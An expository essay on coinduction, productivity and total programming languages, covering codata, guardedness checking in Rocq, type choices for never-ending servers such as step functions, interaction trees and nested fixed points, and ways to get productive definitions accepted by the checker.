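# Coinduction and productivity for programs that must run forever

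## What a checker can ask of a program that never ends

Coinduction and productivity are ideas from programming language theory about endless computation. A productive program may run forever, but it produces each next piece of output after a finite amount of work. Coinduction is a method of proof for objects that have no end, much as induction is for objects that can be built in finitely many steps. Both matter in practice because much useful software is meant to keep running. A web server, for example, reads a request, sends a response and waits for the next request, and its operator would report a fault if it stopped by itself.

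Total languages offer one of the strongest kinds of checking, because their checkers accept only programs that always deliver a result. Where the result is finite, this means that the program finishes with an answer of the right type, whatever the input, and neither crashes nor hangs. Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) are total languages that people use mainly to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Requiring programs to finish is a problem for servers, which have to keep looping. The blog post *Data and Codata* describes the dilemma with two toy languages from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In Bloop, the programmer must say in advance how many times each loop will run, so every program ends and nobody can write an operating system. Floop allows open-ended loops, which make it possible to write an operating system but also a loop that runs forever without outputting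 anything.

### Why anyone would want totality

A program that hangs is a nuisance, but the case for total languages rests on something worse. The computer scientist David Turner made that case in *Total Functional Programming* (2004), and the blog post *Strong functional programming* (2012) retells it with this example:

```
loop :: Int -> Int
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

The first line declares that `loop` takes an integer and returns an integer. Haskell, a widely used functional language, accepts the definition. Functional languages are attractive because a definition is also an equation, so one can reason about a program using ordinary algebra. When `n` is 0, the equation becomes `loop 0 = 1 + loop 0`. Subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved.

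The faulty step is the subtraction. It relies on the rule that e − e = 0, which is true of numbers, but `loop 0` never becomes a number. Theorists handle this by adding to every type an extra value, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), which stands for crashes and endless loops. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) describes the problems that ⊥ introduces. The rule e − e = 0 fails, proof by induction over the natural numbers needs an additional case, and the logical operation "and" splits into four operations, depending on what it does when one side or the other fails to return. Removing ⊥ eliminates these problems.

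Checking matters even more in a proof assistant, because a proof there is a program and the proposition it proves is the program's type. Adam Chlipala's textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.Coinductive* gives a one-line function that only calls itself. If Rocq accepted that function, it would count as a proof of any proposition.

In 1995 Turner proposed a small set of restrictions that a compiler can enforce by checking the program's text. Every basic operation must return a value, even 0/0, which he allowed to be 0. A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as their input, since such types make endless loops possible again. And a recursive function may call itself only on a piece of its own argument. For example, a function that measures a tree may call itself on the branches, which are smaller, so it must eventually reach the leaves. His impression, from his own examples,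 was that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already had this form, and he showed how to rewrite some of the rest.

However the restrictions are designed, they exclude some programs that always terminate. Suppose a total language could express its own interpreter, a function `eval` that takes the code of a program and an input and returns the result. Then one could define `evil c = 1 + eval c c`. This program has a code too, say 666, and running it on that code gives `evil 666 = 1 + evil 666`, which is the `loop` equation again. So the language cannot express its own interpreter, even though that interpreter always terminates. Turner presented this as a choice between security and universality. A universal language can express every terminating program, but it also allows "silly programs which fail to terminate", and there is no general way to tell which is which.

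### Data and codata

Turner himself asked how one would write an operating system if all programs terminate. He answered by treating the operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Both streams are infinite lists, which the restrictions had ruled out, so he reintroduced them as a separate kind of type.

Data are values built in finitely many steps, such as the number 3 or a list of five names. Codata are values defined by what can be observed of them, and they may be infinite. A stream of numbers, for example, is anything of which we can observe a first element and a remainder that is also a stream. The notation `0 :: s` stands for the stream whose first element is 0 and whose remainder is `s`. The symbol `::` is a constructor, one of the basic operations that make values of a type.

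To write down an infinite object in a finite program one uses corecursion, which defines the object by giving its next piece and how the rest continues:

```
zeros = 0 :: zeros
```

Turner described corecursion as the mirror image of recursion. Recursion takes data apart and must call itself on smaller arguments, whereas corecursion builds codata and must add a piece to the result at each call, whatever happens to the arguments. The helper in his Fibonacci stream, `f a b = a :: f b (a+b)`, is productive because each call adds a number to the stream, even though its arguments grow without limit.

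The two kinds of type must be separate because some functions make sense on only one of them. A function that sums a list works on any finite list but never returns a result on an infinite one. *Data and Codata* contrasts it with a function that outputs a running total after each item. With a keyboard for input and a screen for output, this second function becomes a simple cash register that can run forever. Haskell uses a single list type for both finite and infinite lists, so its type checker allows a programmer to pass an infinite list to the summing function. In Turner's discipline, the compiler would reject that call.

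### Productivity

`zeros` never terminates, but it is productive, meaning that every finite part of the infinite object it defines can be computed in finite time. The idea goes back at least to *On the productivity of recursive definitions*, a 1980 note in which Edsger Dijkstra asked when a finite expression can stand for an infinite sequence and proposed showing by induction that a prefix of every length exists. Bertot and Komendantskaya (2008), in *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq*, turn this into a concrete test for streams. A stream is productive if the ordinary recursive function that fetches its element at position n terminates for every n.

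`zeros` passes. Position 0 holds a 0 that is available immediately. Reaching any later position means stepping past a 0 to `zeros` again, with one fewer step to go.

As a definition of a stream, `x = x` fails immediately. Computing the first element of `x` requires evaluating `x`, which leads back to the same definition. *Coco* (Kim, Nam and Hur, 2025) describes the same fault mathematically: the equation does not single out a stream, since every stream satisfies it.

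Filtering is the awkward case, and also the one closest to real software, which spends much of its time discarding input that does not matter:

```
filter p (a :: s) = a :: filter p s    if a passes the test p
                  = filter p s         otherwise
```

Given a test for even numbers and the stream 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, `filter` produces 0, 2, 4 and so on without end. Given an endless stream of 1s, it searches forever and produces nothing. If a stream has two even numbers near the front and only odd ones afterwards, `filter` produces two results and then no more. So `filter` is productive only for inputs in which elements that pass the test keep appearing, and we can't tell from the code of `filter` alone whether an input is like that. Turner met this problem with the sieve of Eratosthenes, the classic program for listing the primes. The sieve never stops producing primes, because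 there are infinitely many, but writing it within his rules requires coding in a bound on the distance from each prime to the next.

Rocq uses a cruder test than productivity, a syntactic condition called guardedness, which requires every corecursive call to be directly under a constructor. `zeros` meets this condition, but `x` and `filter` do not. Bertot and Komendantskaya still define `filter` in Rocq by having the programmer supply evidence that the particular input will keep yielding elements.

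### Responsive instead of finished

People still object to total languages on the grounds that an operating system is not supposed to terminate, as though this were decisive. Conor McBride, a computer scientist who has long argued for total programming, answered the objection on a Haskell mailing list in July 2007, in a thread that *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded* (Elkins, 2007) quotes. He replied that "an operating system is supposed to remain responsive", and that total programs over codata do this.

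Another subscriber asked where waiting for input comes into it. McBride answered with a type called `Punter`. Observing a punter gives a question and a function that takes any answer and returns the punter's next state, which has another question ready. Pairing a punter with a guru who always answers produces an endless stream of questions and answers. The function accounts for the waiting, because the punter completes a finite piece of work to produce each question and then computes nothing until the function receives an answer. A server has the same structure, with requests coming in and responses going out.

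Elkins joked, but fairly objected, that given the right question, the guru might think about it forever. This could happen in Haskell, because the guru is a function from strings to punters, and a Haskell function can loop on some string. It could not happen in a total language, because the checker would accept the guru only if the function returned for every string. The dilemma of the server was only apparent because a server must run forever but no single response has to, so a checker can require each response to finish while letting the outer loop continue.

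McBride also thinks that Turner's choice between security and universality is less stark than it looks. *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* treats a function's type as a promise made by the programmer. For a total function from S to T, the programmer promises a T for every S. A programmer who cannot keep that promise can make a weaker one, for instance to return a process that may never reach a T but that pauses regularly so that whoever is running it can decide whether to carry on. Any computation fits a type like that, including a Turing machine that never halts. The language can still express the program, but the programmer can no longer say that it will certainly produce an answer. This seems right, and it means that the checker's acceptance guarantees more or less depending on the type at which the program was accepted.

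### Induction and coinduction

Besides defining endless objects, one also wants to prove things about them, but ordinary induction starts from a base case, which a stream does not have. *Coinduction* (2015) describes induction as a way of reasoning about least fixed points and coinduction as a way of reasoning about greatest fixed points. A fixed point of a rule F from sets to sets is a set X with F(X) = X. If F is monotone, meaning that adding elements to X never removes elements from F(X), then F has a smallest fixed point and a largest one.

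A machine with four states illustrates both. It can move from *idle* to *busy* and from *busy* back to *idle*. It can also move from *closing* to *off*, but it has no move from *off*.

To find the states that lead to a stop, let F(X) contain *off* and every state that moves into X. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, adds *off*, then *closing*, then nothing more, so the least fixed point is {*off*, *closing*}. Induction is the principle that a property holds of everything in this set if it holds of *off* and, whenever it holds of a state, also holds of every state that moves to it.

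To find the states that run forever, let G(X) be the set of states that have a move into X. Applying G repeatedly to the empty set never adds a state, so we start from all four states and remove those that fail. We remove *off* because it has no move, and then *closing* because its only move was to *off*. The remaining set, {*idle*, *busy*}, is the greatest fixed point of G. Coinduction is the principle that a state belongs to the greatest fixed point if it belongs to some set whose members each have a move to a member of that set. For *idle*, {*idle*, *busy*} is such a set. The proof is finite even though the run is infinite, because we only need to check that *idle* is in the set and that each state in the set has a move that stays in it.

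Equality of streams works the same way. To show that `ones = 1 :: ones` is the same stream as `zeros` with 1 added to each element, we check that both begin with 1 and that their remainders are the same pair of streams again. The proof may use the equality it is proving as an assumption, but only after it has compared the first elements. When the Rocq proof in *Library Cpdt.Coinductive* uses the assumption straight away, Rocq rejects it with the same unguarded-call error it gives for `x = x`, because such a proof is an unproductive program.

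### An untrusted author and a gatekeeper

Turner wanted his language for teaching first-year students. He kept programs and proofs separate and made the rules purely syntactic so that a compiler could enforce them without help. Those features are just as useful when an AI system writes the program. The person who has to run it did not write it, may not have time to read it, and can't assume that the AI was competent or well-intentioned. Testing helps less than usual because each test covers only a finite part of an endless run. For example, a filter that finds no more matching elements after the first million will pass any test that checks only the first thousand.

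The alternative is a gatekeeper, meaning a trusted checker that an AI-written program must pass before it may run. People then need to trust the checker, rather than the author, on the points it checks. The checker can be much smaller than the programs it checks, and it stays the same from one program to the next. This cannot work in general for programs in an unrestricted language, because of the halting problem. It can work in a total language, because the author must write the program in a form the checker accepts, and the checker may reject anything else, including good programs. McBride notes that a language that admits unrestricted recursion gives up its value "as a carrier of checkable evidence", and a gatekeeper depends on such evidence.

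If a server passes a sound checker, and the compiler and machine work correctly, every response arrives after finitely many steps, whatever requests come in and however long the server has been running, a guarantee that no amount of testing can provide.

Productivity still guarantees only that each response arrives after finitely many steps, and that number can be enormous. Turner's rules allow the Ackermann function, a short recursive definition whose value at 4 and 3 has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a server that computed it before replying would pass. Productivity also doesn't guarantee that the responses are correct. A server that answers every request with 0 is the stream `zeros`, which is productive, and so is a server that answers every request with "please wait". Ruling out the second server requires a proof of liveness, that something good eventually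 happens, which productivity alone does not give.

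## Choosing a type for never-ending behaviour

Before a total language can accept a server, the programmer must choose the server's type, which largely determines what the checker's acceptance guarantees. Several types fit the same server, but some of them also fit programs that read requests forever without replying, or that compute forever without reading anything. Acceptance at one of these types does not rule out such behaviour.

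A counter server is enough to show the differences. It keeps a running total, which starts at 0. A client can send it `add k`, which adds the number k to the total, or `reset`, which sets the total back to 0, and the server answers each request with the new total. One small function does all the arithmetic:

```
total n (add k) = n + k
total n reset   = 0
```

The rest of the work is to turn `total` into something that goes on forever.

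### A stream of replies

The most direct version takes a stream of requests and produces a stream of replies:

```
serve n (r :: rs) = total n r :: serve (total n r) rs
```

Manning's *Chapter 11. Streams and processes*, from a textbook on the functional language Idris, presents web servers as programs that turn a potentially infinite stream of HTTP requests into a stream of responses. The corecursive call is directly under `::`, so a guardedness checker accepts the definition, which means that every endless stream of requests gets a reply at every position.

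Unfortunately the type puts no limit on how far ahead the server reads. Here is a variant that a checker accepts just as readily:

```
late n (r :: q :: rs) = total n r :: late (total n r) (q :: rs)
```

Given a complete stream of requests, `late` produces the same replies as `serve`, but it needs the second request before it produces the first reply. If the client waits for each reply before sending its next request, the client and server will wait for each other forever. The two programs are equal as functions from streams to streams, so no property of that function can distinguish the one that works from the one that deadlocks.

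### A step function and its unfolding

The deadlock goes away if the server receives one request at a time and has to answer before it gets another. A step function has this form. It takes the current state and an input to an output and a new state, S × I → O × S, and it terminates. For the counter, the state is the total:

```
step (n, r) = (total n r, total n r)
```

The first component of the result is the reply and the second is the new state. There is no recursion here at all.

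To get endless behaviour from `step`, we need a type of servers that allows a single observation, which is to send a request and receive a reply together with the server that will handle the next request:

```
respond : Server → (Request → Nat × Server)
```

Setzer and Hancock, in *Interactive Programs and Weakly Final Coalgebras in Dependent Type Theory*, give the general form of this type. They start from a set C of commands and, for each command c, a set R(c) of possible responses. A server-side program is then an element of the codata type generated by

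F(X) = (c : C) → (R(c) × X),

so for every command it yields a response of the right type and a program with which to continue. One generic function, which they call `Coiter` and most programmers call `unfold`, builds such a program from any step function and starting state:

```
respond (unfold step s) r = (o, unfold step s')
    where (o, s') = step (s, r)
```

Suppose a client sends `add 5`, then `add 2`, then `reset`. The three rounds are:

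```
respond (unfold step 0) (add 5) = (5, unfold step 5)
respond (unfold step 5) (add 2) = (7, unfold step 7)
respond (unfold step 7) reset   = (0, unfold step 0)
```

`unfold step 0` computes nothing until the first request arrives. Then `unfold` calls `step` once, which gives the reply 5 and a new server, `unfold step 5`. The new server does nothing until the second request. Each observation therefore takes one call of `step`, and the nth reply arrives after n calls. Each call terminates, whatever the state and the request, so every reply arrives after a finite amount of work.

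The same argument holds for every terminating step function, including one that parses a document or searches a database before it replies. The only corecursive definition is `unfold`, which belongs in a library. A programmer writing a server only has to write `step`, which the checker treats like any other function.

*Interactive Programming in Agda* (Abel, Adelsberger and Setzer, 2016) defines an `unfold` for lists that may or may not end. Agda accepts it because each recursive call uses up one observation. The paper then uses `unfold` to generate the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number, replaces an odd number n by 3n + 1, and stops at 1. Whether the sequence reaches 1 from every positive starting number is a notoriously hard question, but Agda accepts the definition without an answer because each step takes only a little arithmetic.

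The drawback is that the state must contain everything the server has to remember. This is easy for a counter, but a server that logs a user in, asks for a file and then asks for confirmation needs a state with a case for each phase, and a reader has to reconstruct the conversation from the cases. Real servers are often written this way anyway. Koh, Li and colleagues (2018), in *From C to Interaction Trees*, verified a small networked server written in C that keeps a separate state machine for each connection, with the states receiving, sending and deleted.

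### Clients, servers and what a reply may be

The `Punter` type that McBride posted to the Haskell mailing list describes the other side of the conversation, because a punter speaks first and then waits. The guru waits first and then answers, which is the same shape as `Server`. For the counter, McBride's function for pairing the two would look like this, with `Ask r k` for a client that sends r and continues as `k` applied to the reply:

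```
talk (Ask r k) server = (r, o) :: talk (k o) server'
    where (o, server') = respond server r
```

The result is a stream of requests paired with replies. It is productive because client and server each do a finite amount of work per round.

Hancock and Setzer, in *Interactive Programs in Dependent Type Theory*, had already developed the client's side into a general account of input and output. A program either finishes with a result or issues a command c and continues according to the response, which belongs to R(c). In the codata version of their later paper, the type for programs that never finish comes from

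F(X) = (c : C) × (R(c) → X).

This type differs from the server's only in who chooses the command. Their looping construct requires the body of the loop to issue at least one command each time round. Without this restriction, a loop body could do nothing but restart the loop, and the program would be unproductive because it would never reach its next command. They call a program normalising if, at the start and after every response, it either terminates or reaches its next command in finite time.

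Because R(c) depends on c, the type can also restrict the replies to each command. If R(`reset`) contains only the number 0, the checker will reject a counter that answers `reset` with anything else. Setzer and Hancock go further and give the interface a state, on which both the available commands and the permitted responses can depend. Abel and colleagues use this to define a stack that offers no "pop" command while it is empty. For the counter, the state can be the running total n, with n + k as both the only permitted reply to `add k` and the next state. A server that passes the checker at this type is correct as well as productive.

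I'm not sure many programmers would want to go that far, though.

The type is now about as detailed as the program, and someone has to read it to know what the checker has verified. A remote client hasn't been checked, so when the available commands depend on the state, code at the boundary must reject requests that the current state doesn't permit.

### Interaction trees

Many servers don't fit the pattern of one request and one reply. They may open a file halfway through, send two messages in a row, or stop. Interaction trees cover all of these cases. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, built them as a library for Rocq, and each node of a tree has one of three forms:

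- `Ret r` stops with the result r.
- `Tau t` takes a silent step, which shows the environment nothing, and continues as the tree t.
- `Vis e k` makes the request e to the environment and continues as `k` applied to the answer.

A server written this way is itself a client, because it asks the operating system to receive and send messages on its behalf:

```
counter n = Vis Receive (λ r →
            Vis (Send (total n r)) (λ _ →
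            counter (total n r)))
```

The notation `λ r →` introduces a function whose argument is r. If the environment returns `add 5` for `Receive`, the tree continues with the request `Send 5` and then becomes `counter 5`, whatever the acknowledgement is.

The type has two parameters, one for the requests a tree may make and one for its result. Choosing an empty result type rules out `Ret`, so the server can't stop. Silent steps remain possible, however, and Rocq accepts this definition:

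```
spin = Tau spin
```

The recursive call is directly under a constructor, so `spin` is guarded. It is also productive, since each node of the tree is available immediately. But every node is a silent step, so a client connected to `spin` would never receive anything from it.

Xia and colleagues included silent steps (`Tau`) because they wanted a type for arbitrary recursive programs. A search that may never succeed is an acceptable definition if each failed attempt produces a `Tau`. Without `Vis`, the type becomes Capretta's delay type, which represents computations that may never finish. Hancock and Setzer's programs have no silent steps, so they can't express general recursion, but they also can't run forever without interacting.

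Silent steps also complicate proofs. Two trees that behave alike may take different numbers of silent steps, so the library compares trees up to finitely many silent steps. Nowak and Rusu (2026), in *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq*, regard these steps as an artificial device for satisfying Rocq's productivity checker, and construct interaction trees without them. This simplifies their proofs, but their type still includes programs that compute forever in silence, represented by the undefined value ⊥. Fadaei Ayyam and Sammler (2025), in *HITrees*, define a variant in the proof assistant Lean as data instead of codata, with recursion as one of its effects. Types called "interaction trees" can therefore give different guarantees, depending on their definitions.

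`spin` lacks responsiveness. *Resumption-based big-step and small-step interpreters for While with interactive I/O* (2011) defines a program as responsive if it always eventually performs input or output, unless it terminates. Anyone using interaction trees must prove responsiveness separately, and it is still weaker than what a client wants. For example, a tree that makes the request `Receive` forever and never sends anything is responsive. Ruling out such a tree requires a statement about the order of events. Yang, Yin and Chen (2026) supply a temporal logic for such statements in *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees*.

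The server that Koh and colleagues verified is a practical example of this. It stores one message and returns it when a client sends a new one, so it closely resembles the counter. An interaction tree specifies the permitted behaviour, and the main theorem states that whatever clients observe over the network could have come from that tree. The theorem rules out a reply to a client that has sent no request. It also allows the server to stop at any point, because a client can't distinguish a stopped server from a network that has started dropping every packet.

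### Finitely many reads between outputs

Some programs have good reason to read several inputs before they produce an output, and a step function with one reply per request suits them badly. Hancock, Pattinson and Ghani (2009), in *Representations of Stream Processors Using Nested Fixed Points*, found a type that permits this but requires the reading to end. It uses both kinds of fixed point, with μ for the least and ν for the greatest:

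```
T_A B = μX. B + X^A
P_A B = νX. T_A (B × X)
```

An element of T_A B is either a finished value of type B or a function that reads an input of type A and returns another element of T_A B. Because this is a least fixed point, every path through the tree reaches a finished value after finitely many reads. In P_A B, the finished value is an output paired with another processor, and because the outer fixed point is the greatest, the outputs continue without end. If we write `Get` for a read and `Put` for an output, the counter becomes:

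```
counter n = Get (λ r → Put (total n r) (counter (total n r)))
```

Suppose a client can announce a batch of m requests and wants one reply for the whole batch. The server reads the announcement, reads m requests by ordinary recursion on m, and then replies. The type admits this server even though no fixed number bounds its reads, since the client chooses m. The type does not admit a server that doesn't reply until it receives `reset`, because a client that only ever sends `add 1` would never get a reply. The type excludes `filter` for the same reason.

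The order of nesting matters. With μ on the outside and ν on the inside, as in μX. νY. (B × Y) + X^A, a program could produce outputs forever but read only finitely many inputs in total, so this type is useless for a server.

Hancock and colleagues also show that the restriction excludes no computable function from streams to streams. Such a function must be continuous, meaning that any finite part of its output depends on only a finite part of its input. Every continuous function has many representations in P_A B, because a tree may read more input than it needs. The deadlocking server `late` therefore has a representation too. The nested type guarantees that a program produces output as long as its input keeps coming, as in a pipeline that processes sensor readings, but not when a client waits for an answer before continuing.

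| Type | What acceptance guarantees | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Function from a request stream to a reply stream | A reply at every position, if requests never run out | Reading ahead and deadlocking |
| Unfolded step function | A reply to each request before the next one arrives | A useless reply, unless the type limits replies |
| Hancock and Setzer's client-side program | The next command, or a result, after finite work | Receiving forever without sending |
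| Interaction tree | The next node after finite work | Silent steps forever, or receiving forever |
| Nested fixed points | Finitely many reads before each output | Reading ahead and deadlocking |

For a server that answers requests, the step function is the best default because it gives the client the strongest guarantee in the table and requires the least from the programmer. Interaction trees are worth using despite their weaker guarantee when the conversation is irregular, or when the program is written in another language and the tree serves as its specification.

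### The driver loop

`unfold step 0` is a value, so nothing has run yet. Other code, called the driver loop, has to fetch a request from the network, pass it to `respond`, send the reply and start again with the next server. The function `talk` could do this inside the language because the client was also a program and the result was a stream. With a real client, the loop must perform actions forever without ever returning, and a total language does not allow such a function.

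Languages deal with this by leaving a small part unchecked. Setzer and Hancock treat execution as an operation outside the theory. *The Agda standard library* represents interactive programs as codata and confines possible non-termination to one function, `run`, which is marked `NON_TERMINATING` in the copy of the file in *PLFA agda exercises*. For Rocq, the library *SimpleIO.IO Monad* declares its looping combinator as a parameter, which has a type but no definition for Rocq to check.

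Idris programmers make the hole smaller still with an idiom called fuel. The library module *Data.Fuel* defines a type whose values are `Dry`, an empty tank, and `More fuel`, a tank with at least one unit in it. The driver for the counter uses one unit per round:

```
run Dry         server = stop
run (More fuel) server = do
    r ← receive
    let (o, next) = respond server r
    send o
    run fuel next
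```

This is ordinary recursion on a finite value, so the checker accepts it. The library function `limit` makes a tank of any chosen size, and `run (limit 3) (unfold step 0)` performs three rounds and stops, which is convenient for testing. To run the server indefinitely, one supplies a tank that never empties:

```
forever = More forever
```

This is an infinite value of a type whose values should be finite, so it can't pass the totality check. The module requires totality everywhere else and exempts this definition with the keyword `covering`, which makes Idris check only that every case has an equation. A function that uses `forever` is not total either, so in practice the main program also needs the exemption, but nothing else does. An answer in the forum thread *how to write a coterminating effectful program* recommends the same arrangement and argues that it doesn't affect the validity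 of everything else.

That is true of the checked code, but the fuel idiom verifies very little about the driver. Suppose the driver's last line were `run fuel server` instead of `run fuel next`. The program would still type-check and be total, but it would start every round from the original server. A client that sent `add 5` and then `add 2` would receive 5 and then 2. People therefore have to read the driver to check that it passes on the new server, decodes requests correctly and sends each reply to the client that asked. They only need to do this once, because the same driver can run every program of type `Server`.

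Drivers for interaction trees need more care. Xia and colleagues run their trees with a short OCaml loop that performs each visible request and continues immediately at each `Tau`. Given `spin`, the loop would occupy a processor forever without making a visible request. A driver can count consecutive silent steps and stop at a limit, using a timeout in place of the missing guarantee. Their loop also relies on unchecked type conversions, because the translation from Rocq to OCaml loses the connection between a request and the type of its answer. A handler that returned text where the tree expected a number could break type safety, and with it the guarantees of the checked program.

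The driver also depends on the code it calls. `receive` may wait forever without harm if no request comes, but a fault in the network code could also make it wait forever, and that would be a failure. Koh and colleagues say their proof relies on the soundness of Rocq and some standard axioms, the specifications they assumed for system calls and library functions, and the operating system with its socket library. They ran the server on CertiKOS, an operating system with its own correctness proof, but the two proofs were not formally connected, and the TCP implementation had no proof.

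## Getting a definition past a guardedness checker

A guardedness checker rarely rejects a server built with `unfold`, because the server's only corecursive definition is in a library and already has the required form. Programmers who define endless objects directly will at some point see Rocq reject a productive definition, with the same error message it gives for one that would hang.

### How Rocq checks a definition

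The test comes from the theory of communicating processes, where Robin Milner first used the idea of guardedness, according to Telford and Turner's *Ensuring the Productivity of Infinite Structures* (1997). Thierry Coquand adapted it to type theory in 1993, and Eduardo Giménez implemented it in Coq. Giménez's *Co-inductive types in Coq* states two conditions. Every corecursive call must come after at least one constructor, and the definition may apply only constructors to the call. The current Rocq Prover manual gives the same rule.

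In practice one can run the test by hand, working through the right-hand side from the outside inwards:

- At a constructor such as `::`, note that everything inside it is guarded, and go on to its arguments.
- At an `if` or a case analysis, check each branch separately.
- At a corecursive call, accept if there was a constructor on the way in. Otherwise reject.
- At any other function with a corecursive call inside its argument, reject, even if there was a constructor on the way in.

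Take the stream that counts upwards from n:

```
from n = n :: from (n+1)
```

The outermost symbol is `::` and the call stands directly inside it, so Rocq accepts, even though the argument grows.

The definition of `filter` has two branches. In the first, the call is under `::`. In the second, where the element fails the test p, the call stands alone, and Rocq reports:

```
Recursive definition of filter is ill-formed.
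...
Unguarded recursive call in "filter p (tl s)".
```

Here `tl` is Rocq's name for `tail`, the function that drops the first element of a stream. The dots stand for a list of the types of the variables in scope, and the full message ends by repeating the whole definition.

The ban on other functions is the condition that causes most false rejections. A small example from Danielsson (2010), in *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages*, shows why it is there:

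```
bad = tail (0 :: bad)
```

The call is directly under a constructor, but `tail` removes that constructor, which leaves `bad = bad`. In general, as Chlipala (2008) explains in *Infinite Data and Proofs*, a function wrapped around the call might take its argument apart and read the first element of the stream that the definition is still constructing. Rocq does not look inside the function to check for this, so it treats the harmless `map`, which applies a function to every element, the same way as `tail`.

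A rejection therefore gives little information about what is wrong with a definition. Giménez contrasts `filter` with the definition `zeros = 0 :: tail zeros`, which Rocq also rejects. The `zeros` equation is a faulty description of a stream that exists, and deleting `tail` fixes it. No rewording can make `filter` work on every input, because the input may contain no element that satisfies the predicate. If the recursive call is inside a call to `map`, the definition may have nothing wrong with it except its form.

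Rocq applies the same test to coinductive proofs, but only once the proof is complete. An automatic tactic can therefore appear to succeed at first even though it has used a statement to prove itself, as in one of Chlipala's examples. The command `Guarded` runs the test on an unfinished proof, so the user can find the offending step earlier.

### Five streams, unfolded by hand

Kim and colleagues built their Rocq library Coco around five small definitions, which are good for comparing methods because they look so alike:

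```
s1 = 0 :: map (+1) s1
s2 = 0 :: map (+1) (map (+1) s2)
s3 = 0 :: 1 :: tail s3
s4 = head s4 :: 1 :: tail s4
s5 = 0 :: head s5 :: tail s5
```

To unfold `s1`, replace the `s1` on the right by its definition:

```
s1 = 0 :: map (+1) s1
   = 0 :: map (+1) (0 :: map (+1) s1)
   = 0 :: 1 :: map (+1) (map (+1) s1)
```

Another round produces a 2, so `s1` is the stream 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each element depends only on the one before it. The same procedure makes `s2` the even numbers, since each element passes through two additions instead of one.

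Dropping the first element from both sides of the definition of `s3` gives `tail s3 = 1 :: tail s3`, so the tail is all 1s and the whole stream is 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on.

The tail of `s4` consists of 1s for the same reason. But the first element of `s4` is defined as itself, so it could be any number. The streams 0, 1, 1, 1, ... and 7, 1, 1, 1, ... both satisfy the equation, and a program that tried to compute the first element would loop.

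`s5` is well defined, though it looks equally circular. Its first element is 0, and its second is `head s5`, which is therefore also 0. Dropping the first element from both sides of the definition gives `tail s5 = head s5 :: tail s5`, which is `0 :: tail s5`, so `s5` consists entirely of 0s.

Rocq rejects all five definitions, although four of them are good. Kim and colleagues compare Rocq with AmiCo, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and with the fixed-point theory in Charguéraud's *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator* (2010). They discuss AmiCo and Charguéraud's theory only for `s1` to `s3`, so the table has dashes for the rest. They state Rocq's rejection explicitly only for `s1`, but the other four rejections follow from the rule.

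| Stream | Contents | Rocq's test | AmiCo | Charguéraud | Coco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s1` | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts, with a manual proof | Accepts |
| `s2` | 0, 2, 4, 6, … | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts, with another manual proof | Accepts |
| `s3` | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts, with a manual proof | Accepts |
| `s4` | First element undetermined | Rejects | – | – | Rejects |
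| `s5` | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | Rejects | – | – | Accepts |

### Rewriting the program

The easiest way to get past a false rejection is usually to write the same stream differently. `s1` is `from 0`, and `s2` is a version of `from` whose step is n + 2. `s3` is `0 :: ones`, and `s5` is `zeros`. The first two rewrites require finding a state, here a number, and writing a step function for it.

There is a price if someone wants to use the original equation, because the programmer must now prove it. To show that `from 0` satisfies the equation for `s1`, it is enough to prove this for every n:

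```
from (n+1) = map (+1) (from n)
```

Both sides begin with n + 1. The rest is `from (n+2)` on the left and `map (+1) (from (n+1))` on the right, which is the same claim with n + 1 in place of n, so the proof follows by coinduction. Three extra lines are reasonable for a stream of numbers, and a server may need no extra work, because its author would normally think in terms of states and requests already.

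Some programs, though, are hard to rewrite with explicit state. Danielsson's hardest example labels a tree level by level, taking labels from streams that the program itself computes from the labels left over. The algorithm relies on this circularity, and it is not obvious what state would replace it.

His own technique keeps the original definition and changes what surrounds it. `s1` would be guarded if `map` were a constructor. So one defines a small language of stream programs in which it is one, written `Map` here, and then an interpreter for that language:

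```
s1P = 0 :: Map (+1) s1P

first (x :: p)  = (x, p)
first (Map f p) = (f x, Map f q)    where (x, q) = first p

run p = x :: run q    where (x, q) = first p
```

`s1P` is a program, not yet a stream. The function `first` computes a program's first element and the program for the remainder. Ordinary recursion suffices because the type of programs allows infinitely many `::` but only finitely many `Map`s in a row. `run` then turns the program into a stream, and its single corecursive call is directly under `::`. None of these definitions violates Rocq's rule.

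Running it shows the drawback:

```
first s1P                        = (0, Map (+1) s1P)
first (Map (+1) s1P)             = (1, Map (+1) (Map (+1) s1P))
first (Map (+1) (Map (+1) s1P))  = (2, Map (+1) (Map (+1) (Map (+1) s1P)))
```

The program grows by one `Map` per element, so each element takes longer than the last. Danielsson reports a much worse case, a similar definition of the Fibonacci numbers for which the interpreter needs a number of additions exponential in n to reach the nth element. A lazy language that runs the definition directly needs only about n additions, because it stores each element once it has computed it. The exponential slowdown would hardly be acceptable in a server. Danielsson recommends the technique mainly for proofs, where running time does not matter.

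The technique is also laborious, because each problem needs its own language and interpreter, and he makes no attempt to automate the work. We also can't simply add a `Tail` constructor to the language. To compute the first element of `Tail p`, `first` would have to run on the program that remains after p's first element, and that program need not be smaller than p. This restriction excludes `bad`, but in this simple form of the technique it also excludes `s3`.

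### Widening the test

One can also change the checker instead of the program. Telford and Turner did this for the total language that Turner had proposed two years earlier. They complained that the usual form of guardedness was too restrictive for everyday programming, and their example was a definition of the even numbers with the same shape as `s1`.

Their analysis assigns every expression a level, which measures how deeply constructors bury the corecursive call:

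- The call itself has level 0.
- An expression that does not contain the call has level ω, which is larger than every number.
- `a :: s` has level 1 plus the smaller of the levels of `a` and `s`.
- `map` leaves the level of its stream unchanged, and `tail` and `head` each subtract 1.

The checker accepts a definition if its level is greater than 0. The level of `s1` is 1 + min(ω, 0) = 1, so the checker accepts it. The level of `ones = 1 :: tail ones` is 1 + min(ω, −1) = 0, so the checker rejects it. This is correct because the definition doesn't determine the stream's second element.

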